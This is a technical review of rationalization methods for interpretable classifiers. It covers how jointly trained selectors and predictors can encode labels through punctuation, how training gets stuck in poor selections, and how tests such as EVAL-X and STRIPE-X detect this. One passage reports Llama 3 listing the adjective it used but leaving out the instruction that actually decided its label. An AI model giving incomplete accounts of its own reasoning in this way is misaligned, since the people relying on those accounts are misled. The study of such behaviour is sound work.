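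Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions provided enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). This check is useful because it doesn't rely on a trained model to judge the selections. However, the methods could select areas of different sizes, and a larger area could have earned a better rank.

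### REAL-X and its costs

REAL-X uses the same kind of judge as the predictor. It trains the two parts on different masks:

- the predictor q maximizes E[log q(Y | R ⊙ X)], where R is random;
- the generator maximizes E[log q(Y | M ⊙ X) − λ Σₜ mₜ], where M is its own mask and λ sets the penalty for each selected word.

The predictor never learns from the generator's selections, so the generator gains nothing from a code such as the comma.

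The comparison with BASE-X is the best evidence that separate training matters. The two models were about equally accurate on the digits, but EVAL-X scored 30 points higher on REAL-X's selections than on BASE-X's. However, the test favors REAL-X, because REAL-X's predictor trains on the same objective as EVAL-X, and so its generator optimizes almost exactly what EVAL-X measures. The radiologists' ranking doesn't have this problem.

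REAL-X has a harder learning problem than a joint model, whose predictor only has to handle the selections its generator makes. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) points out that REAL-X's predictor must work well for arbitrary selections, and that the number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of features.

Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X and INVASE on synthetic data, where they knew which features determined the label. Between 2.6% and 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE. They attribute the difference to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor predict well from random selections.

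### Where the judge can go wrong

Training a judge on texts whose words are kept or hidden by fair coin tosses prepares it poorly for short rationales. In a beer review of 145 words, a random mask leaves about 72 words visible, and almost always between 55 and 90. A 15% rationale has only 22, so the judge would have to extrapolate from much fuller texts. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of 11 features. EVAL-X's scores were at most 0.03 lower on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with 11 features, a judge can be trained on every subset many times, which is impossible for a review.

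This hardly matters for L2X's single pixel, since no judge could reliably identify a digit from one pixel's brightness. But the judge could account for some of the loss in INVASE's and BASE-X's middling scores.

A judge can also be too lenient. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, constructed explanations to encode the label. They ran a film-review classifier to get its predicted label, then selected the words in the review that occur most disproportionately in training reviews with that label. The procedure uses no information from the classifier except the predicted label.

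With ten words per review, the judge's accuracy was 83.7%. With 100 words it was 92.4%, nearly the same as the classifier's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of 10% as the sign of encoding, so EVAL-X did not detect the code at either length.

They also trained four copies of the judge and used them to find a single word in each review that would produce the desired label. The judge was then right 84.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the classifier. REAL-X's generator trains against a similar judge, so it could learn to select words in the same way.

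The judge's prediction from the ten selected words was correct in one sense, because those words, unlike a comma, occur more often in reviews with that label and so are evidence for it. EVAL-X measures whether the words support the label, not whether the classifier relied on them. A very low score is therefore good evidence of encoding, provided the judge is accurate on short inputs, but a high score doesn't rule encoding out.

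### Measuring the choice itself

Puli and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong detectors of encoding. A weak detector gives its highest possible score only to non-encoding explanations, while a strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. In their example of the deciding bit, EVAL-X gives the encoding explanation the better score when only one bit is allowed.

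The same weakness affects REAL-X. Puli and colleagues trained it on images made of four patches, two of which were animal pictures. The color of another patch determined which of the two pictures set the label, "cat" or "dog". When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the picture that set the label and left out the color patch.

Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for information carried by the choice:

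STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[I(Eᵥ; Y | Xᵥ = a)]

EVAL-X here is the judge's average log-probability for the label. Eᵥ indicates whether the generator selected exactly the positions v, and a stands for the words at those positions. The mutual information is zero if the choice of positions reveals nothing about the label beyond what the words reveal. Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20 and use natural logarithms, so 1 bit equals 0.69 units.

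In the thousand reviews, the judge gives each label a probability of 50% when given a comma or a full stop, so the first term is −0.69. If we ignore the position of the marks, the choice between them carries 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. The penalty is 20 × 0.37 = 7.4, and the total is about −8.1. A phrase that indicated the right label 90% of the time without encoding anything would score −0.33.

With two balanced classes, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69 if the estimates are accurate, so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding. REAL-X's selection of animal pictures scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same picture. Under STRIPE-X, REAL-X's selection scored −0.87, while the fixed picture still scored −0.61. Slight encoding could still go undetected, because STRIPE-X penalizes a small amount of encoded information only slightly, even at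 α = 20.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to the language model Llama 3, which they asked to classify short artificial film reviews and list all the words it had used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

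STRIPE-X would be hard to compute for beer reviews. It requires estimating how likely the generator is to select a particular set of positions, and with 20-word rationales almost every review would have its own set. The Llama 3 test avoided this by using reviews with a fixed template and only the five most common selections.

### When the selection depends on hidden words

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem more broadly. Their term "label leakage" means essentially what Puli and colleagues call encoding. They add feature leakage, which occurs if knowing that the selector made the selection changes the probabilities of the hidden features. Their example has two independent bits, and the label is their sum:

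| First bit | Second bit | Label | Shown to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First bit = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second bit = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second bit = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

A predictor normally needs both bits to determine their sum. Here it receives at most one, yet it can always determine the label and even reconstruct the hidden bits. For example, if it receives only the first bit and that bit is 1, the second must also be 1, because the selector would otherwise have shown the second bit.

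Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. This suggests testing a trained generator by changing a word outside the rationale and checking whether the probability of the same mask changes. A single case in which it does proves leakage, but proving that there is no leakage would require ruling out such a case for every possible edit.

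RNP will almost certainly fail this condition, because its generator reads the whole review before selecting anything. The condition is so strict that even a tiny change with no practical effect on the prediction violates it. For text classifiers, it is more useful to measure how much leakage there is than to test whether there is any.

Oosterhuis and colleagues think REAL-X helps but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Their method, SUWR, selects features in steps. At each step, it uses only the features already selected to determine whether to stop or add more. It can't remove a selected feature, so unselected features can't influence the final mask.

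The guarantee would make rationales for text longer. At the first step the selector has seen none of the review, so it must use the same rule for every review. It couldn't scan for the sentence about aroma, so it would have to reveal words by position until it found that sentence, and all of those words would remain in the rationale.

### A test with a known answer

Ellinson and colleagues test selectors on data where a selector can easily encode an important feature by hiding it. In their example, ice cream sells only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. A jointly trained selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions remain perfect, but the explanation for a warm day leaves out the temperature.

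Their theorem extends the one-word code of Jethani and colleagues to features like temperature, where only the range matters, not the exact value. Hiding the feature for one range lowers the usual training loss, because it reduces the length penalty without harming the predictions. The theorem shows that this solution has a lower loss than the intended one, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

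To test whether trained models encode labels in their explanations, Ellinson and colleagues generated examples with 11 random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determined which of the others influenced the label, so a correct explanation must always include it. Since the sign is positive half the time, a selector can omit this number from the explanation in half of the examples without losing accuracy. They ran each method 20 times on each of three such datasets. Run times cover training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000.

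| Method | How often it selected the eleventh number | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |

INVASE's result is almost exactly the 50% that the code would produce. Across the three datasets, it found 83% to 90% of the important features. When Ellinson and colleagues added the eleventh feature wherever it was missing, the figure rose to at least 99.8%, so this feature accounted for nearly all of INVASE's omissions. Jethani and colleagues had obtained rates of 38% to 47% for INVASE and 100% for REAL-X on data of the same design.

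Ellinson and colleagues propose Hide&Seek, which keeps joint training but replaces hidden values with random ones instead of zeros. For example, it replaces a hidden temperature with a temperature drawn from the data, so the predictor can't easily tell that the real value is missing. On credit-card data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels, Hide&Seek identified the important features better than REAL-X in all six settings, although INVASE did much better than both in one of them.

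The method gives up the guarantee that unselected features cannot affect the prediction. Its mask can take any value between 0 and 1, and a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5. A feature with a mask value of 0.3 counts as unselected, but the predictor still receives a blend containing 30% of the feature's real value.

Ellinson and colleagues tested images and tables of numbers, not text. Random replacement will probably work less well for reviews, because neighboring words depend heavily on one another. If "caramel" appeared in a phrase about the glass, a strong language model could probably recognize it as a replacement, and the pattern of replacements could then encode the label.

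## How training links empty words to labels

Tests can reveal a code in a trained model, but no programmer puts it there. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues explain how ordinary training can produce one:

1. The generator reads the whole review, so its choice of words can depend on anything that reveals the label.
2. A word that is equally common in positive and negative reviews can therefore enter the rationale more often for one class.
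3. The predictor sees only rationales and labels, so it learns to treat the word as evidence for that class.
4. The generator now gets a lower loss by selecting the word in that class and omitting it in the other, so training strengthens the imbalance.

### From a small imbalance to a code

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, every review contains one full stop, and the other selected words carry no information. The generator starts with random weights. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, so its average probability of selecting the full stop will rarely be exactly the same for both classes.

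Say it selects the full stop in 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones. The best predictor then gives a positive label a probability of 52% if the rationale contains a full stop and 48% if it doesn't. For a positive review, the cross-entropy is 0.94 bits with the full stop and 1.06 bits without it. Gradient descent therefore makes the generator more likely to select the full stop in positive reviews and, by the same reasoning, less likely to select it in negative ones. The incentive grows as the imbalance grows:

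| Full stop selected in positive reviews | In negative reviews | Loss saved by selecting it in a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 52% | 48% | 0.12 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |

This feedback also trains the generator to distinguish the classes, because it pushes the selection probability up for one class and down for the other.

However, the same arithmetic favors meaningful words. If "stale" occurs mostly in negative reviews, it predicts the label from the start, without help from the generator. The feedback loop explains how a code can begin, but not why training would favor the code over a word that already predicts the label. One possible reason is that a full stop appears in about half of the early rationales and "stale" in very few, so the predictor may learn to use the full stop sooner.

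If codes arise because the predictor learns from accidental selections, a fast-learning predictor should make rationales worse. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained RNP on aroma ratings with 25 combinations of learning rates for the generator and predictor. F1 against the annotated words was 72.9 when the predictor's rate was a fifth of the generator's, between 46.0 and 58.1 when the rates were equal, and 34.5 when the predictor's rate was ten times the generator's. This fits the explanation, although F1 doesn't show whether the poor rationales contained a code.

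Liu, Niu and colleagues also express their argument as a causal graph. Two independent causes become correlated once their common effect is known. For example, if a bell rings only when two tossed coins match, anyone who hears it can infer one coin's result from the other's. Similarly, the selected pattern and the label become correlated once the generator's parameters are known, because each training update changes those parameters by an amount that depends on both.

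This part of the argument applies only to the reviews used in training, because new reviews did not influence the parameters. A code works on new reviews only if the generator can predict their class from the text.

### A predictor trained on random words

To show that a predictor can learn from nearly empty rationales, Liu, Niu and colleagues removed prediction accuracy from the generator's objective, so training only pushed the generator to select about 10% of each review, in effect at random. They trained a predictor on these selections, using the aroma labels, and compared it with one trained on full reviews.

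The predictor trained on random words was about 95% accurate on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of the full-text predictor. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate when given the same random words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the words contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned to rely on trivial patterns.

The 58% probably understates how much sentiment the words contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on reviews with 90% of the words hidden. A more serious problem is that the predictor trained on random words did poorly on validation reviews. The training set had 30,338 reviews, and the generator selected about 14 words from each, so most selections were probably unique, and a large enough network can memorize their labels. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*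 (Liu, Deng and colleagues) similarly reports that completely random selection makes the predictor ineffective because the rationales contain too little signal.

A code that signals the label with a comma or a full stop would also work on new reviews. Nothing in this experiment trained the generator to develop such a code, because it received no feedback about labels. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a predictor will fit labels to nearly meaningless words. It doesn't test whether the generator's choices become correlated with the label or whether training strengthens that correlation.

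### Searching for the code with an attacker

Liu, Niu and colleagues propose adding a third network, the attacker, as a remedy. Like the generator, it selects words from a review, but it is trained to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and flip the prediction. This is harder when the predictor relies on real praise, because negative reviews contain little of it.

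Write Z for the generator's selection, A for the attacker's and f for the predictor. With two classes, the three networks minimize these cross-entropies:

- the generator minimizes H(Y, f(Z)), as in RNP;
- the attacker minimizes H(1 − Y, f(A)), where 1 − Y is the wrong label;
- the predictor minimizes H(Y, f(Z)) + H([0.5, 0.5], f(A)).

The predictor's extra term, which Liu and colleagues call the instruction, trains it to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's words. For each batch of reviews, the training program first updates the generator and the predictor, then holds them fixed while it updates the attacker. The attacker has the usual penalty on length but not the penalty on breaks, because Liu and colleagues expect trivial patterns to be scattered.

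The instruction raises the generator's loss for using a code but doesn't rule the code out. Suppose the generator selects a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The attacker then selects the full stop from every negative review. For each full stop with a target of 100% positive, the predictor now receives another with a target of 50%, so its best output is the average, 75%. The prediction is still correct, but the generator's loss rises from 0 to 0.42 bits. The loss would stay at 0 if the generator instead selected a phrase that occurs in every positive review and no negative one, because the attacker couldn't select that phrase from a negative review.

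Liu and colleagues derive the same 75% for reviews that contain both praise and criticism. They show that the predictor will still give genuine praise at least a 75% probability of being positive if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. This is reassuring about real rationales, but the calculation applies equally to a perfect code.

### Results of the attack

When Liu, Niu and colleagues trained an attacker against ordinary RNP, it flipped the predictor's label at a high rate on all three beer aspects. With the instruction, the attacker succeeded around 50% of the time. A predictor that still relied on the perfect code above would be fooled every time, since 75% is more than half, so the drop suggests that the models relied less on such codes.

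The high success rate against RNP is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish between two faults. The predictor may have learned to associate empty words with a label, or it may be responding to the wrong aspect of the review. For example, a review that praises a beer's aroma may criticize its taste, and the attacker can flip the label by selecting the criticism. Liu and colleagues welcome the instruction's effect in such cases, because it teaches the predictor to ignore comments about other aspects.

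The instruction also improved the overlap with human annotations. The table shows RNP's F1 without and with it, at three rationale lengths.

| Aspect | 10% of words | 20% of words | 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

The average gain is 4.4 points. On hotel reviews, F1 rose from 47.1 to 51.7 for location, from 33.5 to 47.1 for service and from 31.6 to 36.4 for cleanliness. The method also improved the shared-encoder model, FR, in all 12 of these settings, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. With the language model BERT in place of the smaller recurrent networks, FR's F1 for appearance rose from 26.4 to 33.6, which is still poor.

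The benefit is probably real but modest. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so a gain of a few points in one setting is weak evidence. The improvement in every setting is better evidence, although the settings share data and a seed. On two graph datasets, where they averaged over five seeds, RNP's F1 rose by 3.6 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 3.6 before the change.

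### Starting from a code

Liu, Wang and colleagues built a code into the generator and tested whether joint training would remove it. They first trained the generator alone to make the first digit of its mask match the review's label. It learned to select the first word of a positive review and skip the first word of a negative one. They stopped when the digit matched the label in more than a chosen share of reviews (60%, 65%, 70% or 75%). They then trained the generator jointly with a randomly initialized predictor on palate ratings, using the settings that had worked best in the ordinary experiment.

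They did the same with the shared-encoder model, in which the generator and predictor read text with the same network. The top row of the table shows the results without a planted code.

| Threshold for the planted code | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | Shared-encoder accuracy | Shared-encoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 65.5 | 89.7% | 67.0 |
| 60% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
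| 70% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

RNP's accuracy stayed between 84% and 88% while its F1 fell from 43.9 to 8.8. Annotators had marked 12.4% of the words, so choosing 14.7% at random would have given a higher F1, about 13.5. RNP's rationales therefore mostly missed the sentences about palate. The shared-encoder model's F1 also fell, but never below 51.

In the last row, RNP's first mask digit matched the label in 75.5% of reviews before joint training, yet the final accuracy was 87.6%. Either joint training made the code more reliable, or the other selected words added information. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy and overlap, so the results don't show which. Checking how often the final generator selected the first word in each class would help settle this.

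The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because they appear to come from the annotated reviews, which are overwhelmingly positive. The palate set has 785 positive and 20 negative reviews, so a predictor that labeled every review positive would be 97.5% accurate. Such a predictor is unlikely, though, because the training classes were balanced.

An experiment with an artificial starting point can show that ordinary training doesn't reliably correct a bad selection and that accuracy may not reveal it, but not how often training reaches such a selection by itself. A randomly initialized generator doesn't begin with a first digit that matches the label in 70% of reviews, and without the planted code RNP's F1 was 65.5, almost as high as the shared-encoder model's. Pretrained networks may be more realistic. Storek and colleagues list biases from pretraining as one cause of degeneration,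 separate from a code that the two networks develop together.

### Signs of a code without a planted start

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, looked for similar problems in models without a planted code. They trained RNP on hotel reviews, then gave its predictor the full reviews. For cleanliness, the predictor had done well on the rationales but labeled every full review negative. For service, it recognized only 1% of the positive reviews.

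A punctuation code would produce this result, because a predictor that treats a dash as a sign of a negative review will label almost any full review with dashes negative. A predictor trained on about a tenth of the words may also fail on full texts because they look so different from its training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. The predictor for location had trained on rationales of similar length, and it recognized 66.4% of the positive full reviews with a precision of 92.0%.

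The same paper reports that RNP with BERT was 92.1% accurate on beer appearance, but its rationales had an F1 of only 20.5, when random selection of the same length would score about 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that powerful pretrained models can recognize very small deviations in the rationale. This result is the clearest sign that training from an ordinary start can lead to nearly arbitrary rationales. But low overlap doesn't prove there is a code, because correlations in the reviews can also cause it.

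### Correlations already in the data

Ratings of different beer aspects are correlated, by up to 79.1% in the data of Lei and colleagues, so a generator trained on smell ratings may select the comment about palate. This rationale is wrong for the task, but its words predict the label whichever network selects them. When the generator instead uses commas as a code for the label, the prediction depends on the generator's choice.

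*Invariant Rationalization* shows that a pattern in the training data alone can make punctuation predict the label. Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to IMDB film reviews so that the mark matched the class 90% of the time in one half of the training set and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, the link between mark and class was reversed. RNP selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews, and its accuracy on the test set was 72.3%. The rationale resembles the comma code, but here the generator doesn't need to recognize the class. It can select the added mark from every review because the mark itself is evidence of the class.

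To remedy this, Chang and colleagues divide the training data into groups, called environments, in which such correlations differ in strength. They penalize the generator if knowing the environment helps to predict the label from the rationale. Their model never selected the added punctuation and was 87.1% accurate on the test reviews. But a generator that encodes the label in what it selects could still pass this check. If it recognizes the class equally well in every environment, the comma it selects predicts the label equally well in all of them.

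Conversely, the attack can miss correlations that were already in the data. If reviews with a bad smell rating rarely praise the palate, the attacker can rarely select such praise, and the predictor can keep using it as evidence about smell. Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore trained on the less correlated beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had prepared. Any remaining spurious correlation is then more likely to come from selection, although the aspects are still somewhat linked.

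Accuracy and F1 alone can't distinguish the two causes. When Chang and colleagues deliberately trained RNP on beer reviews with highly correlated ratings, its validation accuracy for appearance was 77.7% with 20-word rationales, but its F1 was only 12.3. The planted code gave a similar result, but here comments about other aspects are enough to explain it. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) describes correlated and decorrelated datasets for the same beer aspects, which would allow a direct comparison. Decorrelating the ratings should reduce reliance on comments about other aspects, but it would not remove a code based on the generator's own prediction.

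## How the two parts lock each other into a poor selection

A model trained on beer aroma ratings can settle on the wrong sentence even if the right one would give better predictions. Suppose the generator has been selecting comments about color. The predictor has learned to predict only from those, so it does badly when given a comment about smell, and the generator gets a lower loss by continuing to select color comments. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking.

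Interlocking concerns how training gets stuck, while degeneration concerns what the rationale contains. A model that predicts aroma ratings can lock onto a comment about color, which is the wrong rationale but still informative, because color and aroma ratings are correlated. A meaningless selection can lock in the same way, which is probably what happened when Liu, Wang and colleagues planted a code in RNP's generator. But preventing interlocking won't help if a code has the lowest loss of all solutions, because successful training will then lead to that code.

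### Two sentences and two equilibria

Yu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trap with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 predicts the label better. They treat training as a game in which the generator chooses a sentence and the predictor chooses which sentence to fit. Both receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss. The numbers are invented:

| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
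|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, where both networks use sentence 1. If a poor start leads both to sentence 2 instead, the payoff is −2. If only the generator then switches to sentence 1, the predictor receives a sentence it can't use and the payoff drops to −10. If only the predictor switches, the payoff drops to −20. Neither network can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The pair that uses sentence 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, because a change by one network alone lowers the payoff from −1 to −20 or −10.

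Both networks have to change together to get from −2 to −1. Gradient descent updates both, but it computes each network's update as if the other stayed the same.

The table leaves out gradual change. If the generator selects sentence 1 in a tenth of all texts, this trains the predictor on it a little, which might be enough to start moving the two parts toward the better solution.

### Why mixed selections have a high loss

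Let p be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. The average loss is p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 19p with the predictor that fits sentence 1, and 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p with the predictor that fits sentence 2. If the predictor is always the better of the two for the current p, the loss is the lower of these two values. It rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Gradient descent therefore moves toward sentence 2 from any starting point below p = 2/3.

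Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has this kind of shape in general. Write πᵢ(X) for the probability that the generator selects sentence i of text X, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the cross-entropy of a predictor with parameters θ that receives only that sentence. The loss is

L(π, θ) = E[Σᵢ πᵢ(X) ℓᵢ(θ)]

For a fixed predictor, this is linear in the selection probabilities. Let L\*(π) be the loss with the best predictor for the policy π, so L\*(π) is the minimum of L(π, θ) over θ. A minimum of linear functions is concave, meaning that for any two policies π¹ and π² and any β between 0 and 1,

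L\*(βπ¹ + (1 − β)π²) ≥ βL\*(π¹) + (1 − β)L\*(π²)

The loss on the right is no higher than the loss on the left, because each policy on the right has its own predictor, while a single predictor on the left has to handle a mixture of both policies.

A concave function has its low points at the corners of its domain, not in the interior. Here, a corner is a policy that selects one particular sentence of each text with certainty. There are very many corners, and gradient descent can end at a poor one because every small step away from it raises the loss.

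The theorem does not make every corner a trap, because a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could read both sentences as well as the two specialists do, the loss would be p + 2(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2 to 1 as the generator moves to sentence 1. The trap in the example therefore depends on a predictor that does badly on sentences it rarely sees, through limited capacity or too little training. Between two opposite label codes, the loss rises and then falls even with an ideal predictor, because a generator that mixes the codes equally conveys no information about the label.

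The proof covers the selection of exactly one sentence. For a mask of several words, the same argument applies to the probabilities of whole masks, but only partly to the probabilities of single words. If the model selects each word independently, the probability of a mask is a product with one factor per word. The loss is then concave in each word's probability when the others are fixed, but not necessarily in all of them together.

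### Soft attention

An attention model gives each sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and its predictor receives every sentence scaled by its weight. The model combines the sentences before making a prediction, whereas the selection loss averages the results of separate predictions. Since the predictor still receives sentence 1 even at a low weight, it can learn to use that sentence.

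Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the attention loss is convex rather than concave in the weights under two main conditions. The loss must curve upward strongly enough as the weights change, and a predictor tuned to one set of weights must not do much worse on another. They concede that some of these assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice, so they add a case with an ideal predictor and word vectors that all point in different directions.

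That case shows a weakness of the approach. An ideal predictor can recognize every word from a scaled-down copy, so any set of positive weights gives it the full text and the same loss. The two parts don't lock each other into a poor selection, but the loss also gives the generator no signal about which sentence is better. Yu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an attention model can do best by giving the larger weight to the less informative sentence.

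Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, found similar trade-offs with images. They made mosaics of five pictures, one of which showed a car, plane or bird and determined the label. A "focus" network weighted the pictures and a classifier predicted the label. With soft attention, the focus network improved quickly at first but faltered later, and it often still spread its weight over several pictures at the end. With hard attention, which classifies single pictures, learning began slowly and the focus network often ended up putting nearly all its weight on one picture, whether or not it was the right one.

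They attribute the difference to how good the focus must be before the classifier's loss can get close to zero. Under hard attention, any weight on background pictures adds training examples that don't help tell the labels apart, so the loss can't reach zero until the focus is perfect. Under soft attention, the loss can approach zero with a moderately good focus, so improving the focus further would lower the loss very little.

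### A2R, a model with two predictors

To combine the two approaches, Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale". Its generator produces one set of attention weights, which the model uses in two ways. An attention predictor receives the whole text with these weights. A rationale predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights, as in an ordinary select-then-predict model. The training objectives are:

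- the rationale predictor minimizes its own prediction loss + λ × JS;
- the generator and the attention predictor minimize the attention predictor's loss + λ × JS.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when they agree. The generator learns only through the attention predictor, but the JS term penalizes the generator if the selected words don't support the same prediction. After training, the model discards the attention predictor, so unselected words still can't reach the remaining predictor.

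With λ at 0, the generator would be trained on the pure attention loss. Raising λ moves that loss toward the hard-selection loss. Yu, Zhang and colleagues aim for a point between the two, where the loss has no hump but its minimum is still at a good selection. They set λ to 1 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy's results suggest relying on soft attention early in training and hard selection later. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had tried a simple version of this, raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. The results were slightly worse in almost every setting.

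### Trials with a biased start

To provoke interlocking, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then started normal joint training with a new generator. The first sentence usually describes appearance and contains the marked rationale in only 0.5% of test reviews for aroma and 0.2% for palate, so a generator that keeps selecting it is almost always wrong. Both models selected whole sentences.

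| Aspect and epochs of biased training | RNP F1 | A2R F1 | RNP selects first sentence | A2R selects first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

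A2R escaped more often than RNP, but it also failed after 20 epochs on palate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues repeated that trial with λ at 0, so that the generator used only soft attention. The generator still selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. Soft attention should not interlock in theory, so they suspect saturation, meaning that the overtrained predictor may have assigned such extreme probabilities that its gradients almost vanished. Saturation could also have contributed to RNP's failures, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of concavity.

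RNP was still 75.6% accurate when it selected the first sentence of every palate review, but this may not mean that the sentence was informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues count 6,740 positive and 2,000 negative reviews in the palate validation set, so always answering "positive" would be right 77% of the time. If the 75.6% comes from that set, the locked model did no better than a constant answer.

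An experiment with added punctuation is better evidence of a trap. Yu, Zhang and colleagues put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence, and the mark matched the class in 70%, 75% or 80% of reviews. At 80%, RNP selected the first sentence in at least 99.9% of test reviews for both aspects. Its F1 was 3.4 for aroma and 0.6 for palate, compared with 53.2 and 43.5 for A2R. A2R was also more accurate, at 85.8% against 83.3% for aroma and 83.6% against 82.0% for palate. RNP had therefore failed to find an available solution that was better even at prediction.

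### Results on ordinary reviews

Without any planted bias, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance (72.8 and 72.9). Yu, Zhang and colleagues link this pattern to the course of training. They found that RNP selected comments on the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs on aroma or palate, but they saw no severe interlocking for appearance. On film reviews with marked phrases, A2R's F1 was 34.9 and RNP's was 24.1.

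The advantage was less consistent in a later test. In 2022, Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt A2R for their paper *FR* so that it selected individual words. Its F1 was higher than RNP's on four of six beer and hotel aspects, though by only 0.2 points on appearance. It was lower on palate (57.4 against 65.5) and hotel location (43.1 against 47.1). The paper's own method competed with both A2R and RNP, so an interest in promoting that method doesn't explain why A2R fell behind RNP.

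Liu, Wang and colleagues also repeated the biased-start experiment with their shared-encoder model. After 20 epochs of biased training on palate, its F1 was 52.9, compared with 0.6 for A2R. Their 2023 method, which aligns rationales with the full text, reached 59.8. These models selected words and A2R selected sentences, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference can hardly account for a gap of more than 50 points. Models can evidently escape interlocking, and A2R is not the most reliable way to achieve this. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) also objects that A2R can't guarantee that interlocking won't occur and that it needs a tuned weight λ.

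### A better rationale that the predictor has never seen

The concavity theorem assumes that the predictor is always the best one for the current policy. Liu, Deng and colleagues explain the trap without this assumption. They start by writing the cross-entropy as the sum of the entropy H(Y|Z), which depends only on how informative the rationale is, and the predictor's misfit. The generator should minimize the entropy, but its feedback is the sum.

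Suppose the current rationales indicate the right label 80% of the time and the predictor fits them perfectly. Their cross-entropy then equals their entropy, 0.72 bits. A better set of rationales would indicate the right label 90% of the time, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. But if the predictor has never seen these rationales and gives each label a probability of 50%, their cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the generator keeps the worse ones. Even an imperfect fit could make the generator switch. If the predictor gave a probability of 70% to the label the better rationales indicate, their cross-entropy would be 0.64 bits, which is below 0.72.

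Liu, Deng and colleagues suggest that the misfit is about equal for all rationales at the start, when both networks are random. The generator then tends to select informative words, which would explain why RNP often finds fairly good rationales. Problems begin when the generator concentrates on these words too early.

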